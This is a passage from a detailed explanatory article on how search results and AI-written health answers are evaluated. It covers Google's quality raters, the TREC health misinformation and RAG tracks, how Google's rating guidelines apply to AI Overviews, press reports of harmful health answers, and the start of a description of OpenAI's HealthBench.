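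The government's lawyer made the same point with the example of hanging a 500-pound picture. A person who has done it before judges the search results with knowledge that a rater may lack. Nayak agreed, but said raters should put themselves in the position of a typical user, who has probably never hung one and wants to understand the steps. If the steps are wrong, though, both the user and the rater could miss the error, and the picture could fall and injure someone.

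Raters also have to guess what the searcher wanted. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft compared labels from contract raters and from an AI model with careful feedback from real searchers. The model's labels matched the searchers' preferences better than the raters' did and cost a fraction as much, but their accuracy depended on the prompt, and even simple paraphrases changed it. Microsoft used this kind of labeling for Bing at large scale, and in 2024 other researchers released an open version called UMBRELA.

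The result was an early sign that model graders could replace raters for some work. But a model that perfectly matched searchers' preferences would also repeat their medical mistakes.

### Training the search engine on its own test

Google uses ratings to train some of its ranking systems as well as to test them. Nayak confirmed this for several models, including RankBrain, which adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. Google trains RankBrain first on searches and clicks, then fine-tunes it on raters' grades. Nayak said the grades alone would not be enough to train it.

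Later documents show that the practice is widespread. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Google's engineers fit most ranking signals to data such as page content, users' clicks and raters' labels. Search Engine Roundtable (2025), citing a court document, reports that another model, RankEmbed BERT, uses raters' scores and 70 days of search logs. It finds pages close in meaning to the query, which helps with unusual questions.

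Oard calls this "teaching to the test". Google's expert had measured a gap of 3.9 points between Google and Bing, in Google's favor, with a margin of error of about 0.3. Oard argued that the true gap was smaller because Google's systems, unlike Bing's, had learned from Google's ratings what its raters prefer.

The same circularity could hide errors in health results. If raters regularly prefer polished pages to accurate ones, a model trained on their grades will learn to rank polished pages higher. The score will then go up because raters approve of the new results. Using separate queries for training and testing would not solve this, since raters with the same habits and instructions would grade both. Google's other signals, including clicks, may offset some of the bias, but clicks won't help when searchers make the same mistake as raters.

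Oard also found problems with what the raters saw. In a 2020 document, Google compared two ways of testing itself against Bing and asked why the results were so different. In one, the copied Bing pages did not use the user's location, which made Google look much better. In the other, both search engines knew the location, but Bing's results included maps and listings while Google's were only plain links. Google's expert replied that Google had since fixed its problems with copying Bing's pages. Oard doubted that this covered every problem, but he had no estimate of how much the location issue changed the 3.9-point gap. The small margin of error could not settle this dispute, because it reflects only how precisely Google measured the gap, not whether the comparison was fair.

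### When there is no list to grade

Google could compute IS scores for Bing, which also returns a page of results for each query, but not for TikTok. Nayak said Google had compared itself with the video app because young people increasingly look for information there. When the government's lawyer asked whether Google computed IS scores for TikTok, Nayak answered, "We can't do IS because it's a different experience." Google had to study TikTok more qualitatively.

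AI-written answers create a similar problem inside Google's own search engine. Google stores a grade for a particular result and query, and can reuse it when a web page moves from third place to first because the page usually stays the same. Raters can grade an AI-written answer too, but Google can't reuse that grade in the same way. The model may write a different answer each time, so the text a new version produces may have no earlier grade.

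Giving an answer the same grade as a similar one would be risky. "Take one tablet every four hours" and "take one tablet every hour" are worded almost identically but could have very different consequences. Google could still reuse its grades for the pages an answer cites, but those grades would not have revealed the mistake about Yo-Yo Ma.

Google now runs so many tests that grading everything again for each one would be impossible. If each of the 616,386 experiments on the trial chart needed new grades for 15,000 answers, raters would have to produce about 9.2 billion grades a year. With 16,000 raters, each would have to grade nearly 1,600 answers every day of the year. Many experiments wouldn't affect the answers, and Google could use smaller sets of queries, but a smaller set would make it even easier to miss a rare, dangerous answer.

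People can, however, write a rubric once and use it for every version of an answer. A person or model still has to check each new answer against the rubric, but no one has to make the medical judgments behind it from scratch each time.

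## The TREC evaluations: from health pages to the facts in an answer

Every year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public test of search systems called the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC. Research groups get the same questions and documents, and each submits the ranked lists its system produces. NIST's raters, called assessors, then judge documents from near the top of those lists. Unlike Google, which keeps its raters' grades private, TREC publishes its questions, instructions and grades, so outsiders can check how a system got its score.

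From 2019 to 2022, TREC included a track on health misinformation. According to NIST, one of the organizers' goals was to find ways to predict how good people's decisions would be after seeing a set of search results. The track counted a page with wrong medical advice as harmful and scored a system lower for showing it than for showing a useless page. Earlier search evaluations had usually treated a bad page as a waste of the reader's time.

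### Questions with a known answer

For the 2021 track, the organizers wrote 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" Half the treatments worked and half didn't. The organizers based each answer on a source they considered credible and recorded the link, according to Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*. They answered no to the question about ice, citing an American hospital system's website.

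The linked evidence could be unusual. For the 2022 question "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", the answer was "no" and the link went to the website of the company that makes WD-40. A manufacturer's advice against an extra use for its product is fairly persuasive, but it isn't clinical trial evidence. TREC (2022) describes the answers as the organizers' best understanding of current medical practice and warns people not to base medical decisions on them.

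Raters judged each page on three things, according to TREC's assessing guidelines (2021).

- *Usefulness*: would someone with this question find the page useful in deciding? A page can be useful even if it is wrong, because misinformation does its damage when people take it for useful information.
- *Supportiveness*: does the page encourage the treatment, discourage it or do neither?
- *Credibility*: is the source low, good or excellent?

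Correctness is not on the list because the raters did not judge it. The organizers determined it afterwards: if a page encouraged using ice and the recorded answer was no, they marked it incorrect. The raters didn't need to know the answer, and their instructions were not to refer to it.

This avoids much of the difficulty that Google's raters face with medical pages. A rater with no medical training may not know whether ice is bad for burns, but can easily tell whether a page recommends it. Somebody makes the medical judgement once per question, and it then applies to every page.

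In 2019, raters recorded whether a page called the treatment effective, ineffective or inconclusive (NIST, *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track*, 2020). In 2020, the questions were all about COVID-19, and TREC told raters to record the page's answer regardless of what they believed themselves (TREC, 2020). An extra task that year was to find every harmful page in the collection (*University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, 2021).

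In 2022 the raters first judged each page's usefulness and recorded its yes or no answer without being told the correct one. Then, according to TREC's assessing guidelines (2022), the organizers told them the correct answer and showed them pairs of pages that gave it. For each pair, the raters chose the page more likely to lead a searcher to the right decision. They could therefore prefer a page with a clear explanation to one that gave only the answer.

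### Credibility without research

In its guidelines for judging credibility, TREC credits Google's handbook for the concepts of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, and for the example of cdc.gov, the US public health agency's website. TREC asks raters for their "expert opinion" on credibility, but the guidelines don't mention any medical qualification.

TREC's raters had less information than Google's, who must research a site's reputation. In 2021, TREC told its raters not to click links or look anything up, so they had to judge credibility from the page and its source. This made them more likely than Google's raters to trust a polished site selling a useless remedy.

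The guidelines also bring correctness back into the credibility grade by listing claims that contradict well-known medical consensus as a sign of low credibility. A rater who knows that ice harms burned skin might mark down a page recommending ice for burns, while one who doesn't might rate the same page excellent.

The organizers tried to separate the two in a letter they sent the raters partway through the 2022 judging. They wrote that a page recommending bleach injections could still be credible if it cited a lot of studies and its writing inspired confidence.

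### Scoring a dangerous ranking

For 2021, Clarke and colleagues combined the three judgements into a preference value for each page. Correct pages got 7 to 12, pages that took no side got 1 to 6, useless pages got 0, and incorrect pages got −1 to −3. Greater credibility raised the value of a correct page but lowered that of an incorrect one, so incorrect pages that looked completely trustworthy got the lowest value.

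Suppose a search engine returns these four invented pages for the question about ice.

| Position | Page | Judgements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-known health site recommending ice | Very useful, incorrect, excellent credibility | −3 |
| 2 | Hospital page warning against ice | Very useful, correct, excellent credibility | 12 |
| 3 | Forum post recommending ice | Useful, incorrect, low credibility | −1 |
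| 4 | Newspaper article warning against ice | Very useful, correct, good credibility | 10 |

TREC compares the search engine's list with two others. The helpful list contains the correct and neutral pages, best first, so here it has the hospital page and then the newspaper article. The harmful list contains the incorrect pages, worst first, so it starts with the health site. A measure called compatibility scores how similar the search engine's list is to each of these. A good system has high compatibility with the helpful list and low compatibility with the harmful one.

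A simplified version is easy to work out by hand. At each position, take the pages shown so far and find the share that also appear in the same number of places at the top of the helpful list. For the four positions, the shares are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, which add up to 1.33. A list that began with the hospital page and the newspaper article would total 3.17, so the search engine scores 1.33 / 3.17, or 0.42, for help. The same calculation with the harmful list gives 0.84 for harm. Help minus harm is −0.42. (The real measure gives extra weight to the top positions and looks much further down the list.)

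Replacing the health site at the top with a page about icing a sprained ankle, which is useless for a burn, leaves the help score at 0.42 but lowers harm to 0.18, so the difference rises to +0.24. The search results are much better, even though they include no new helpful page. A score based only on usefulness would have fallen, because the new list has three useful pages instead of four.

### What the systems achieved

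In 2021, an ordinary keyword search scored 0.122 for help and 0.144 for harm, so its results were slightly closer to the harmful list than to the helpful one. The automatic system with the best difference between the two scores got 0.195 for help and 0.153 for harm, so it found more of the good pages than the keyword search did, but also more of the bad ones.

Some groups did far better by giving their systems the recorded answer. Two of these submissions scored about 0.298 for help and 0.040 for harm, and beat a submission in which people had searched for correct pages. Much of the difficulty seems to have been knowing which answer was right, since systems that had the answer could rank pages with wrong answers lower.

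In 2022, the organizers hid the answers until after the evaluation. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, reports that the best system still scored higher for help than a keyword search on the same questions (0.350 versus 0.199) and lower for harm (0.089 versus 0.149).

The organizers also had systems answer the 50 questions directly with yes or no. The top entry, apparently built on OpenAI's GPT-3, got 43 right. It answered no to six questions whose correct answer was yes, and yes to one whose correct answer was no. The same group submitted entries that seem to have reversed the predictions on purpose, and one such ranking scored 0.109 for help and 0.279 for harm. A search engine that predicts an answer and then picks pages to match it will badly mislead people when the prediction is wrong.

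NIST's raters finished only 35 of the 50 questions in 2021, even though they looked at just the top 20 results from the submissions that counted for judging. The organizers suspected that the finer credibility scale, the hard-to-read text extracts and an overly broad definition of usefulness had slowed the raters. In 2022, the raters finished 45 questions. Neither year's overview appears to report how often two raters agreed.

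### Do wrong results change people's decisions?

The penalty for harmful pages makes sense only if people believe what they find. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) tested this. Two of the researchers, Clarke and Smucker, later helped run the TREC track. The paper opens with the case of Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer. His family reportedly spent about $30,000 on an experimental treatment at a hospital he had found through the search engine Baidu. The treatment didn't help, and he died in 2016.

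In the experiment, 60 university students decided whether each of ten treatments helps, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence. Five of the treatments worked and five didn't, according to systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools the evidence from clinical studies. For two treatments, the students answered without any search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two wrong or the reverse. The researchers also varied whether the highest-ranked correct result was in first or third place.

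A decision counted as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth. "Inconclusive" was always wrong but not harmful, because the person would presumably keep looking.

| Search results | First correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Third place | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly wrong | First place | 23% | 35% |
| None | | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct | Third place | 59% | 13% |
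| Mostly correct | First place | 70% | 6% |

The students did worse with mostly wrong results than with no results, and worse than the 33% they would have got by picking one of the three options at random. The mostly wrong results always included two correct pages, one of them in the top three. Half the students who had no search results correctly said that cinnamon does not help diabetes, but none of those who saw mostly wrong results about it did.

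When the search results were mostly wrong, students who said they were quite familiar with the treatment were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Even the first group did no better than people who had seen no results.

This is unusually direct evidence that the quality of search results changes what people decide, because Pogacar and colleagues checked whether people got the right answer. Google had instead checked its quality score against how much people used Search.

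The students were pretending to have a medical question, though, and had no illness or money at stake. They couldn't run another search or ask a doctor. The eight-to-two mix was lopsided, although the researchers cite earlier work in which about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results claimed the treatment in question helped.

The experiment supports penalizing wrong pages more strongly than it supports the exact scores TREC gives. Position matters a great deal in the TREC calculation, but moving the first correct result from third place to first had no statistically significant effect in the experiment, perhaps because it included only 60 students. The researchers also didn't vary credibility separately, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong page from a respected source does more harm than a wrong forum post.

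### Does it matter who the raters are?

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges were experts in the task who had written the questions, "silver" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written them. The three groups often disagreed about which documents were relevant, and their judgments led to small but consistent differences in the scores and rankings of search systems.

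The researchers concluded that bronze judges might not be able to replace the experts. But a version of the abstract on NIST's website, listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), says bronze judges may be able to do so, with some caution. In both versions, the researchers prefer gold judges. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues explain in *The CSIRO Enterprise Search Test Collection* that the questions came from staff who handle public information at Australia's national science agency, so the subject was far from medicine.

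Expert judges make mistakes too. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote web search questions, judged the results themselves, and compared their grades with those of outside judges. The outsiders marked more pages as relevant. The researchers then rechecked pages that they had rejected and the outsiders had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant. Judges' motivation and training seemed to matter more than whether they had written the questions.

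Sakai and colleagues also mention a 2008 study by Kinney and others, in which experts and generalists judged the same web results. The generalists' labels were inaccurate, but became more accurate when an expert wrote down what the searcher was trying to find. That fits the design of the health track, where an expert source supplied the medical answer and raters only had to read.

Studies of medical relevance judgements are harder to compare. In *Improving a gold standard*, Wilbur and Kim used several people's ratings of pairs of articles from MEDLINE, an index of medical research, to predict what future judges would say. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about relevance, but it can't show whether a treatment works.

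### From pages to facts and citations

A correct yes or no can still leave someone with a burned hand unsure what to do. In 2024 TREC began evaluating full answers in a track on retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind AI Overviews. Systems had to write an answer, split it into sentences and cite the passages behind each one. The questions came from Bing's search logs and covered many subjects, including how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

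TREC checked whether each answer contained the facts it needed, called nuggets, which are a few words long. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports about 14 nuggets per question when people wrote them or edited a model's list, and about 18 when a model worked alone. Nuggets are either vital or good to have, and people were stricter than the model about what counts as vital. A person or a model then decides whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

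The other check was whether the citations support the answer. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. A rater reads a sentence and a passage it cites, and chooses full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). A sentence without a citation gets 0. Weighted precision is the average score of the cited sentences, and weighted recall is the average score of all sentences, so leaving out citations lowers only the recall.

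Here is a short invented answer to the question about ice, with its citation scores.

| Sentence | Cited page | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the burn under cool running water. | Hospital page with the same instruction | 1 |
| Don't use ice, because it damages the skin and leaves scars. | Hospital page that mentions damage but not scars | 0.5 |
| Rub in some butter to ease the pain. | Blog that recommends butter | 1 |
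| Cover the burn loosely with cling film. | None | 0 |

Precision is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, and recall is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63.

For the nuggets, suppose the vital facts are to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes, not to use ice, and to get medical help if the burn is large or deep. The answer includes the advice about ice. It only partly matches the advice about water because it doesn't say how long, and it leaves out when to get help. It scores 1 out of 3 if only complete matches count, or 1.5 if a partial match earns half a point.

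The worst sentence in the answer recommends butter, which traps heat and can make a burn worse. Neither check catches it. The nugget score counts only the facts that should be in the answer, so deleting the sentence wouldn't change that score. Deleting it would lower the citation scores, with precision falling from 0.83 to 0.75 and recall from 0.63 to 0.50, because the blog does recommend butter.

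The Health Misinformation Track would have marked the blog as incorrect and penalized a system for showing it, because the track treated harmful pages as worse than useless ones. These two scores include no such penalty. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) lists an empty test submission with a score of 0, so even an answer that recommends butter scores higher than no answer if it also contains one of the required facts.

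Scoring with nuggets does detect the missing advice on when to get help. The nuggets resemble physicians' rubrics, but a physician can also write a criterion that deducts points for recommending butter.

### Looking for evidence against a claim

TREC's BioGen track, which also began in 2024, applies sentence-by-sentence citation to biomedical questions. Systems have to support each statement with documents from PubMed, the public database of medical research.

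According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), one of the track's two tasks in 2025 asked systems to find documents that contradict a claim as well as ones that support it. For the burn answer, a system would have to look for research showing that butter is a bad treatment, even though the cited page recommended it. This restores some of the health track's focus on wrong advice, but nobody has to record the right answer in advance.

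It also depends on the system finding the contradiction. "Butter helps burns" and "butter does not help burns" have almost the same words, so a search method that looks for similar text can easily confuse them. If no one has published a study of a new remedy, the system may find nothing that contradicts a claim about it.

### Human raters and GPT-4o

Systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, so Thakur and colleagues limited the work by having raters check only the first. Covering 45 submissions on 36 questions still took 10,907 human judgements. They also gave the same sentences and passages to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to test whether a model could do the checking.

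NIST's raters labeled 22 of the questions without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and they chose the same label as the model 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three labels, they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.33. On the other 14 questions, the raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. It is unclear whether seeing the label helped raters notice something they had missed or led them to go along with it.

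When the human raters worked on their own, they found no support in 35% of cases, while GPT-4o found no support in 18%. If the raters were right, GPT-4o accepted many citations that did not support the sentence.

The original raters may have been wrong. Another person rechecked 537 of the pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original raters (0.07). Thakur and colleagues designed this recheck to study disagreements, so neither figure is strong evidence of agreement on ordinary cases. In one example, an answer said that Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning about relationships. The cited passage quoted someone calling her "way less naive". The human rater chose "no support" and the model chose "partial support", which looks like the better label under TREC's definitions.

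The ranking of the 45 submissions was much more consistent. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was above 0.79. Leaving ties aside, the human and model scores put about nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. GPT-4o was therefore reasonable for judging which of two systems cites its sources better, but a single label from it or from a human rater was weak evidence about whether a particular sentence had support.

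## Google's extension of page rating to AI-written answers

Google's search raters judge AI Overviews on a scale designed for ordinary search results. Google could use its existing method because it had been answering some questions directly on its results pages for years. For example, someone who searched for "calories in a banana" could read the number in a box without opening a website, and raters already had rules for grading the box.

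### Rating the box and the page behind it

Google calls each item on the results page a result block. An ordinary web result has a title, an address and a short description, and people have to click to get the rest. A special content result block shows the content itself, such as a weather forecast, a calculator or a short answer. One kind is the featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from a web page and displays prominently with a link.

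What the rater grades for Needs Met depends on the block and the task.

| Block or task | What the rater grades |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web result | The linked page |
| Special block that most people wouldn't click | The block |
| Special block that some or many people would click | The block and possibly the linked page, and both must be helpful for a high rating |
| Task that asks for "Block Content Needs Met" | Only the block, without opening any links |
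| Task that asks for "Landing Page Needs Met" | Only the linked page or pages |

Page Quality is simpler. If a task asks for it, the rater always bases it on the linked page.

One of Google's examples shows why the two ratings need to be separate. Someone asks how many octaves a guitar has, and the block gives the number for a piano. The block is rated Fails to Meet because the answer is wrong, but it links to a good page about pianos, whose Page Quality is between Medium+ and High. Separate ratings would also suit the AI Overview that got Yo-Yo Ma's induction wrong while linking to the correct website.

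Before rating a short factual answer in one of these boxes Fully Meets, raters must confirm that it is accurate and agrees with expert consensus where there is one. Google's examples of failing answers include a wrong phone number for Air Canada, "mañana" as the Spanish for "wedding", and the claim that a man named Werner Bösendörfer invented stairs. A rater can check each of these with one good source or common sense, but often can't check medical advice that way.

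Google tells raters not to penalize special blocks for being out of date, because raters grade screenshots, sometimes hours or days after Google created the task. This rule makes sense for a stock price, but if raters applied it to AI Overviews, it could excuse a real error, such as recommending a medicine that the manufacturer had recalled a month earlier. Google allows exceptions in the instructions for particular tasks.

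### The examples added in September 2025

In September 2025, Google added examples for newer features such as AI Overviews to the handbook. It told Search Engine Land that the update "makes no change to our rating guidance." The new handbook has six more Needs Met examples than the January version (Google, 2025).

| Query | Grade | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| How tall was Julia Child | Fully Meets | Complete, correct and easy to read |
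| How much does a camel cost (searcher in Las Vegas) | Moderately Meets | A helpful start, but doesn't fully cover what someone in Las Vegas might want to know |
| Djokovic's fastest serve | Slightly Meets | Says "over 200 km/h" instead of giving the exact speed |
| Which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in | Slightly Meets | The page is trustworthy and accurate, but readers have to infer the answer |
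| Non-dairy options at two ice cream shops | Fails to Meet | Mentions one option at one shop, so there is nothing to compare |
| How long the film *Oppenheimer* is | Fails to Meet | The page only quotes an actor who thinks it is almost three hours |

Google doesn't say in its explanations which of these results are AI Overviews. Haynes (2025), who publishes a workbook on the guidelines, counts three: one rated Slightly Meets and two rated Fails to Meet. Google's wording suggests a slightly different set, most likely the answers about the camel, the serve and the ice cream. Google calls the camel answer "the overview", and its objection to the *Oppenheimer* result concerns the linked page.

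Google marks down all three answers for missing information and doesn't identify any false statements in them. These examples give raters some practice in spotting omissions, but only easy ones. When a question asks about two ice cream shops and the answer covers one, anyone can see what is missing. A question about when to go to the emergency room doesn't list the symptoms that a good answer should include, so raters can't find a missing symptom just by comparing the answer with the question.

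None of the six new examples is about health or money. In its reasons for the three likely AI Overviews, Google doesn't mention whether the cited pages support the text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that the AI Overview examples resemble those for featured snippets and knowledge panels, which are boxes of facts about a person, place or thing. That fits Google's statement that its guidance hadn't changed.

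Raters may receive instructions beyond the public handbook. Google says raters work on many kinds of projects and mentions project-specific instructions, so it could have given them more detailed rules for AI-written answers.

### Applying the criteria to a medical answer

Suppose a parent searches for "baby has a fever what to do" and gets this invented AI Overview:

> Fever usually means the body is fighting an infection. Offer plenty of fluids and dress your baby lightly. You can give acetaminophen or ibuprofen every four to six hours. Call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days.

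It links to six pages, from a children's hospital, a government health service, a drug manufacturer, a pharmacy chain, a parenting magazine and a forum.

The answer reads well but has at least two serious faults. The usual gap between doses is four to six hours for acetaminophen but six to eight hours for ibuprofen. The answer also leaves out that a baby under three months old with a temperature of 100.4°F (38°C) or higher needs medical care right away.

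Under Google's rules, a rater could grade this text for Needs Met but not for Page Quality, which applies to the linked pages. The pages from the hospital, the health service and several of the other sources might deserve a High rating.

| Criterion | Does it work? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unchanged | The text is meant to help, but so is every other AI Overview |
| Harm | Unchanged | Bad dosing advice is dangerous wherever it appears |
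| YMYL topic | Unchanged | A baby's fever is a health topic in any format |
| Accuracy | Unchanged | The rater can compare the advice with expert consensus |
| Talent or skill | Mostly unchanged | The rater can judge how clear the writing is |
| Effort | Needs a new definition | Google means work by human beings |
| Originality | Needs a new definition | The text is supposed to reflect other pages |
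| Creator | Needs a new definition | Nobody wrote these sentences |
| Reputation | Needs a new definition | There are six publishers, plus Google |
| Experience | Has no object | The model has never looked after a sick baby |
| Expertise | Needs a new definition | There is no author whose qualifications the rater can check |
| Authoritativeness | Needs a new definition | The go-to source may be one of six |
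| Trust | Same meaning, less evidence | Raters normally use the creator's experience, expertise and authoritativeness to judge it |
| Needs Met | Mostly unchanged | The text either helps the parent or doesn't |

Originality is a particularly poor criterion for rating AI-written answers. Google wants raters to consider whether a page offers something that other websites don't. In an AI Overview, a medical claim that appears on none of the cited pages is a warning sign, so a rater who rewarded originality could reward unsupported claims.

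**Who is the creator?** Google defines a content creator as the person or organization that created the content. The staff of the children's hospital wrote one of the sources, but they never told anyone to give ibuprofen every four hours. The model produced that sentence, but it isn't a person or organization with a track record in medicine to investigate. Google is the creator under the closest existing rule, which makes website owners ultimately responsible for content others create on their behalf, as when a small business hires a web developer.

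That seems a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't help a rater tell a good AI Overview from a bad one, because they all have the same creator.

Rating an AI-written answer by Google's own reputation has the same drawback. Averaging the six publishers' reputations could hide a bad source, because five respected websites would outweigh a forum post that supplied the most dangerous sentence. Using the lowest of the six reputations would be too strict if the forum post had supplied only a tip about singing to the baby.

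The most sensible choice is to judge the source of each claim and to be strictest about claims that could hurt someone. But this wouldn't catch the ibuprofen mistake either. The hospital's page may give the correct time between doses for acetaminophen, and the manufacturer's page the correct time for ibuprofen. Both sources have good reputations, but the model merged their advice into one wrong sentence.

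The visible links may not show everything that went into the answer, either. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a document that Google published in November 2026. The model works from snippets of web pages, and Google chooses which supporting links to show, partly for clear layout and varied sources. A page could therefore influence the text without appearing beside it. The snippets may also omit a warning further down the hospital's page.

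An AI Overview can turn personal experience into medical advice, which Google wants from experts. For example, a parent might write on a forum, "We gave ours a dose every four hours and he was fine by morning," and the model might turn this into "You can give a dose every four hours." A rater who sees only the AI Overview can't tell that the advice came from one family's experience.

### Noticing what is missing or mixed up

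Needs Met carries over best to AI-written answers because Google already used it to rate text on the results page. Few medical answers could get the top grade. Google treats "who is graves disease named after" as a question with one short answer, but "graves disease" as a broad query with no single answer. The fever query is more like "graves disease", so its highest realistic grade is Highly Meets.

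Google's standard for that grade would cover the missing warning, because it says comprehensiveness may be critical for YMYL queries when a short answer could mislead people. But the rater has to realize that the answer is incomplete to apply this standard. In another of Google's examples, a news article about falling leaves gets only Slightly Meets for "allergy symptoms", partly because it doesn't cover food allergies. Most adults know that food allergies exist, but far fewer know that a fever is more dangerous in a two-month-old than in a two-year-old.

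A rater who read the hospital's page would probably find the warning there, but Google forbids raters from opening the links in a Block Content task. In an ordinary Needs Met task, raters may consider the linked pages if they think some people would click the links. Searching Google for the question might produce another AI Overview that also omits the warning.

The ibuprofen mistake would be even harder to find. A rater who opened only the hospital's page would see "every four to six hours" and might conclude that it supported the sentence. To catch the error, the rater would have to check the sentence's claims about acetaminophen and ibuprofen separately. Google's public handbook doesn't appear to tell raters to do this.

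The grade therefore depends heavily on the rater's knowledge. The advice could harm a baby, so a rater who noticed both faults should choose Fails to Meet, but one who missed both could reasonably choose Highly Meets because the answer is clear, relevant and apparently well sourced.

### Raters working outside their expertise

Google tells search raters to release a task (give it back) if they still don't understand the query after researching it. In December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, lost a similar option.

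TechCrunch reported that month that contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic had previously been allowed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under new instructions from Google, they could no longer do this and had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a task if the prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required special consent.

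Google replied that raters do many kinds of work and give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said this feedback, like its search ratings, doesn't directly affect its algorithms.

Google's point about style is reasonable, since someone with no medical training can usefully say whether dosing instructions are confusing. But a high grade for clarity could be mistaken for approval of the dose unless Google keeps the two separate. The note would help if Google used it to send the answer to an expert, or at least to ignore the grade for accuracy. The reporting didn't establish what happened to the notes.

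Raters also have to recognize that they lack knowledge before they will write the note. They probably will when an answer is about a rare heart condition. But the advice about the baby's fever is in plain English, and many raters have given a child ibuprofen, so they might understand every word and see no reason to add a note.

In September 2025, GlobalLogic workers who rated Gemini and AI Overviews told the Guardian about problems with short time limits and tasks outside their expertise. One said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words. Another said she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer even though she wasn't an expert. These are a few people's accounts, and conditions may differ between projects and companies.

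Even so, 15 minutes would be tight for the fever answer. Reading the six linked pages at roughly three minutes each would take about 18 minutes, not including the time needed to research the publishers' reputations or check a dose.

### The Guardian's investigation of health answers

In January 2026, the Guardian reported health charities' and other experts' views on some of Google's AI Overviews. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reports that experts described one that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods as "really dangerous". Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying. People with this cancer often lose a lot of weight and need the calories to be strong enough for treatment.

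An ordinary rater could easily have missed this, because many respected health websites advise the general public to eat less fat. The rater would need to know that these patients are an exception, or find a specialist page that says so.

Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) summarizes other findings. One AI Overview wrongly listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A woman with symptoms might take a recent normal result as a reason not to see a doctor. The mental health charity Mind said some answers about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice." The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found that repeating the same search produced different answers based on different sources.

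Google said the vast majority of its AI Overviews were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets. The Guardian's examples can't disprove this, because a collection of bad answers doesn't show how common they are. But Google doesn't appear to have published the data behind its comparison. Even if the two are equally accurate, a featured snippet is easier to check because it comes from a single page, where readers can find out who wrote it and read the surrounding text.

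Google also objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". The missing parts would matter if they corrected the advice, but people may also read only part of an answer. In a later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports that Google was playing down warnings that its medical advice might be wrong. The Guardian found that the warning appeared only after people clicked "Show more", and then below the additional advice. Raters who see the whole answer could therefore give credit for a warning that many searchers never see.

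Google removed some answers. The Guardian's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* (2026) names two searches that no longer produced an AI Overview, one for the normal range for liver blood tests and one for liver function tests. The newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced one. Removing answers one query at a time is quick, but people can ask about the same test in dozens of ways.

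Google left other disputed answers in place. It said its own team of clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it. Ordinary raters can't provide this kind of expert check. But Google doesn't appear to have published the clinicians' individual judgments or said how many answers they considered wrong.

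Google also does not say in its summary of the review whether the clinicians looked for missing information, such as how age and sex affect the liver test ranges.

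## HealthBench: marking answers against criteria written by physicians

For HealthBench, a test released in 2025, OpenAI had physicians list what the answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. An AI model then checks each answer against that list.

### How physicians built the test

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of about that size whose members cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

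The conversations are realistic but are not real consultations. OpenAI generated some with AI models and took others from sessions in which people tried to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. In Inspect Evals' example, a woman with type 2 diabetes who is scared of needles and about to start insulin asks what she should know.

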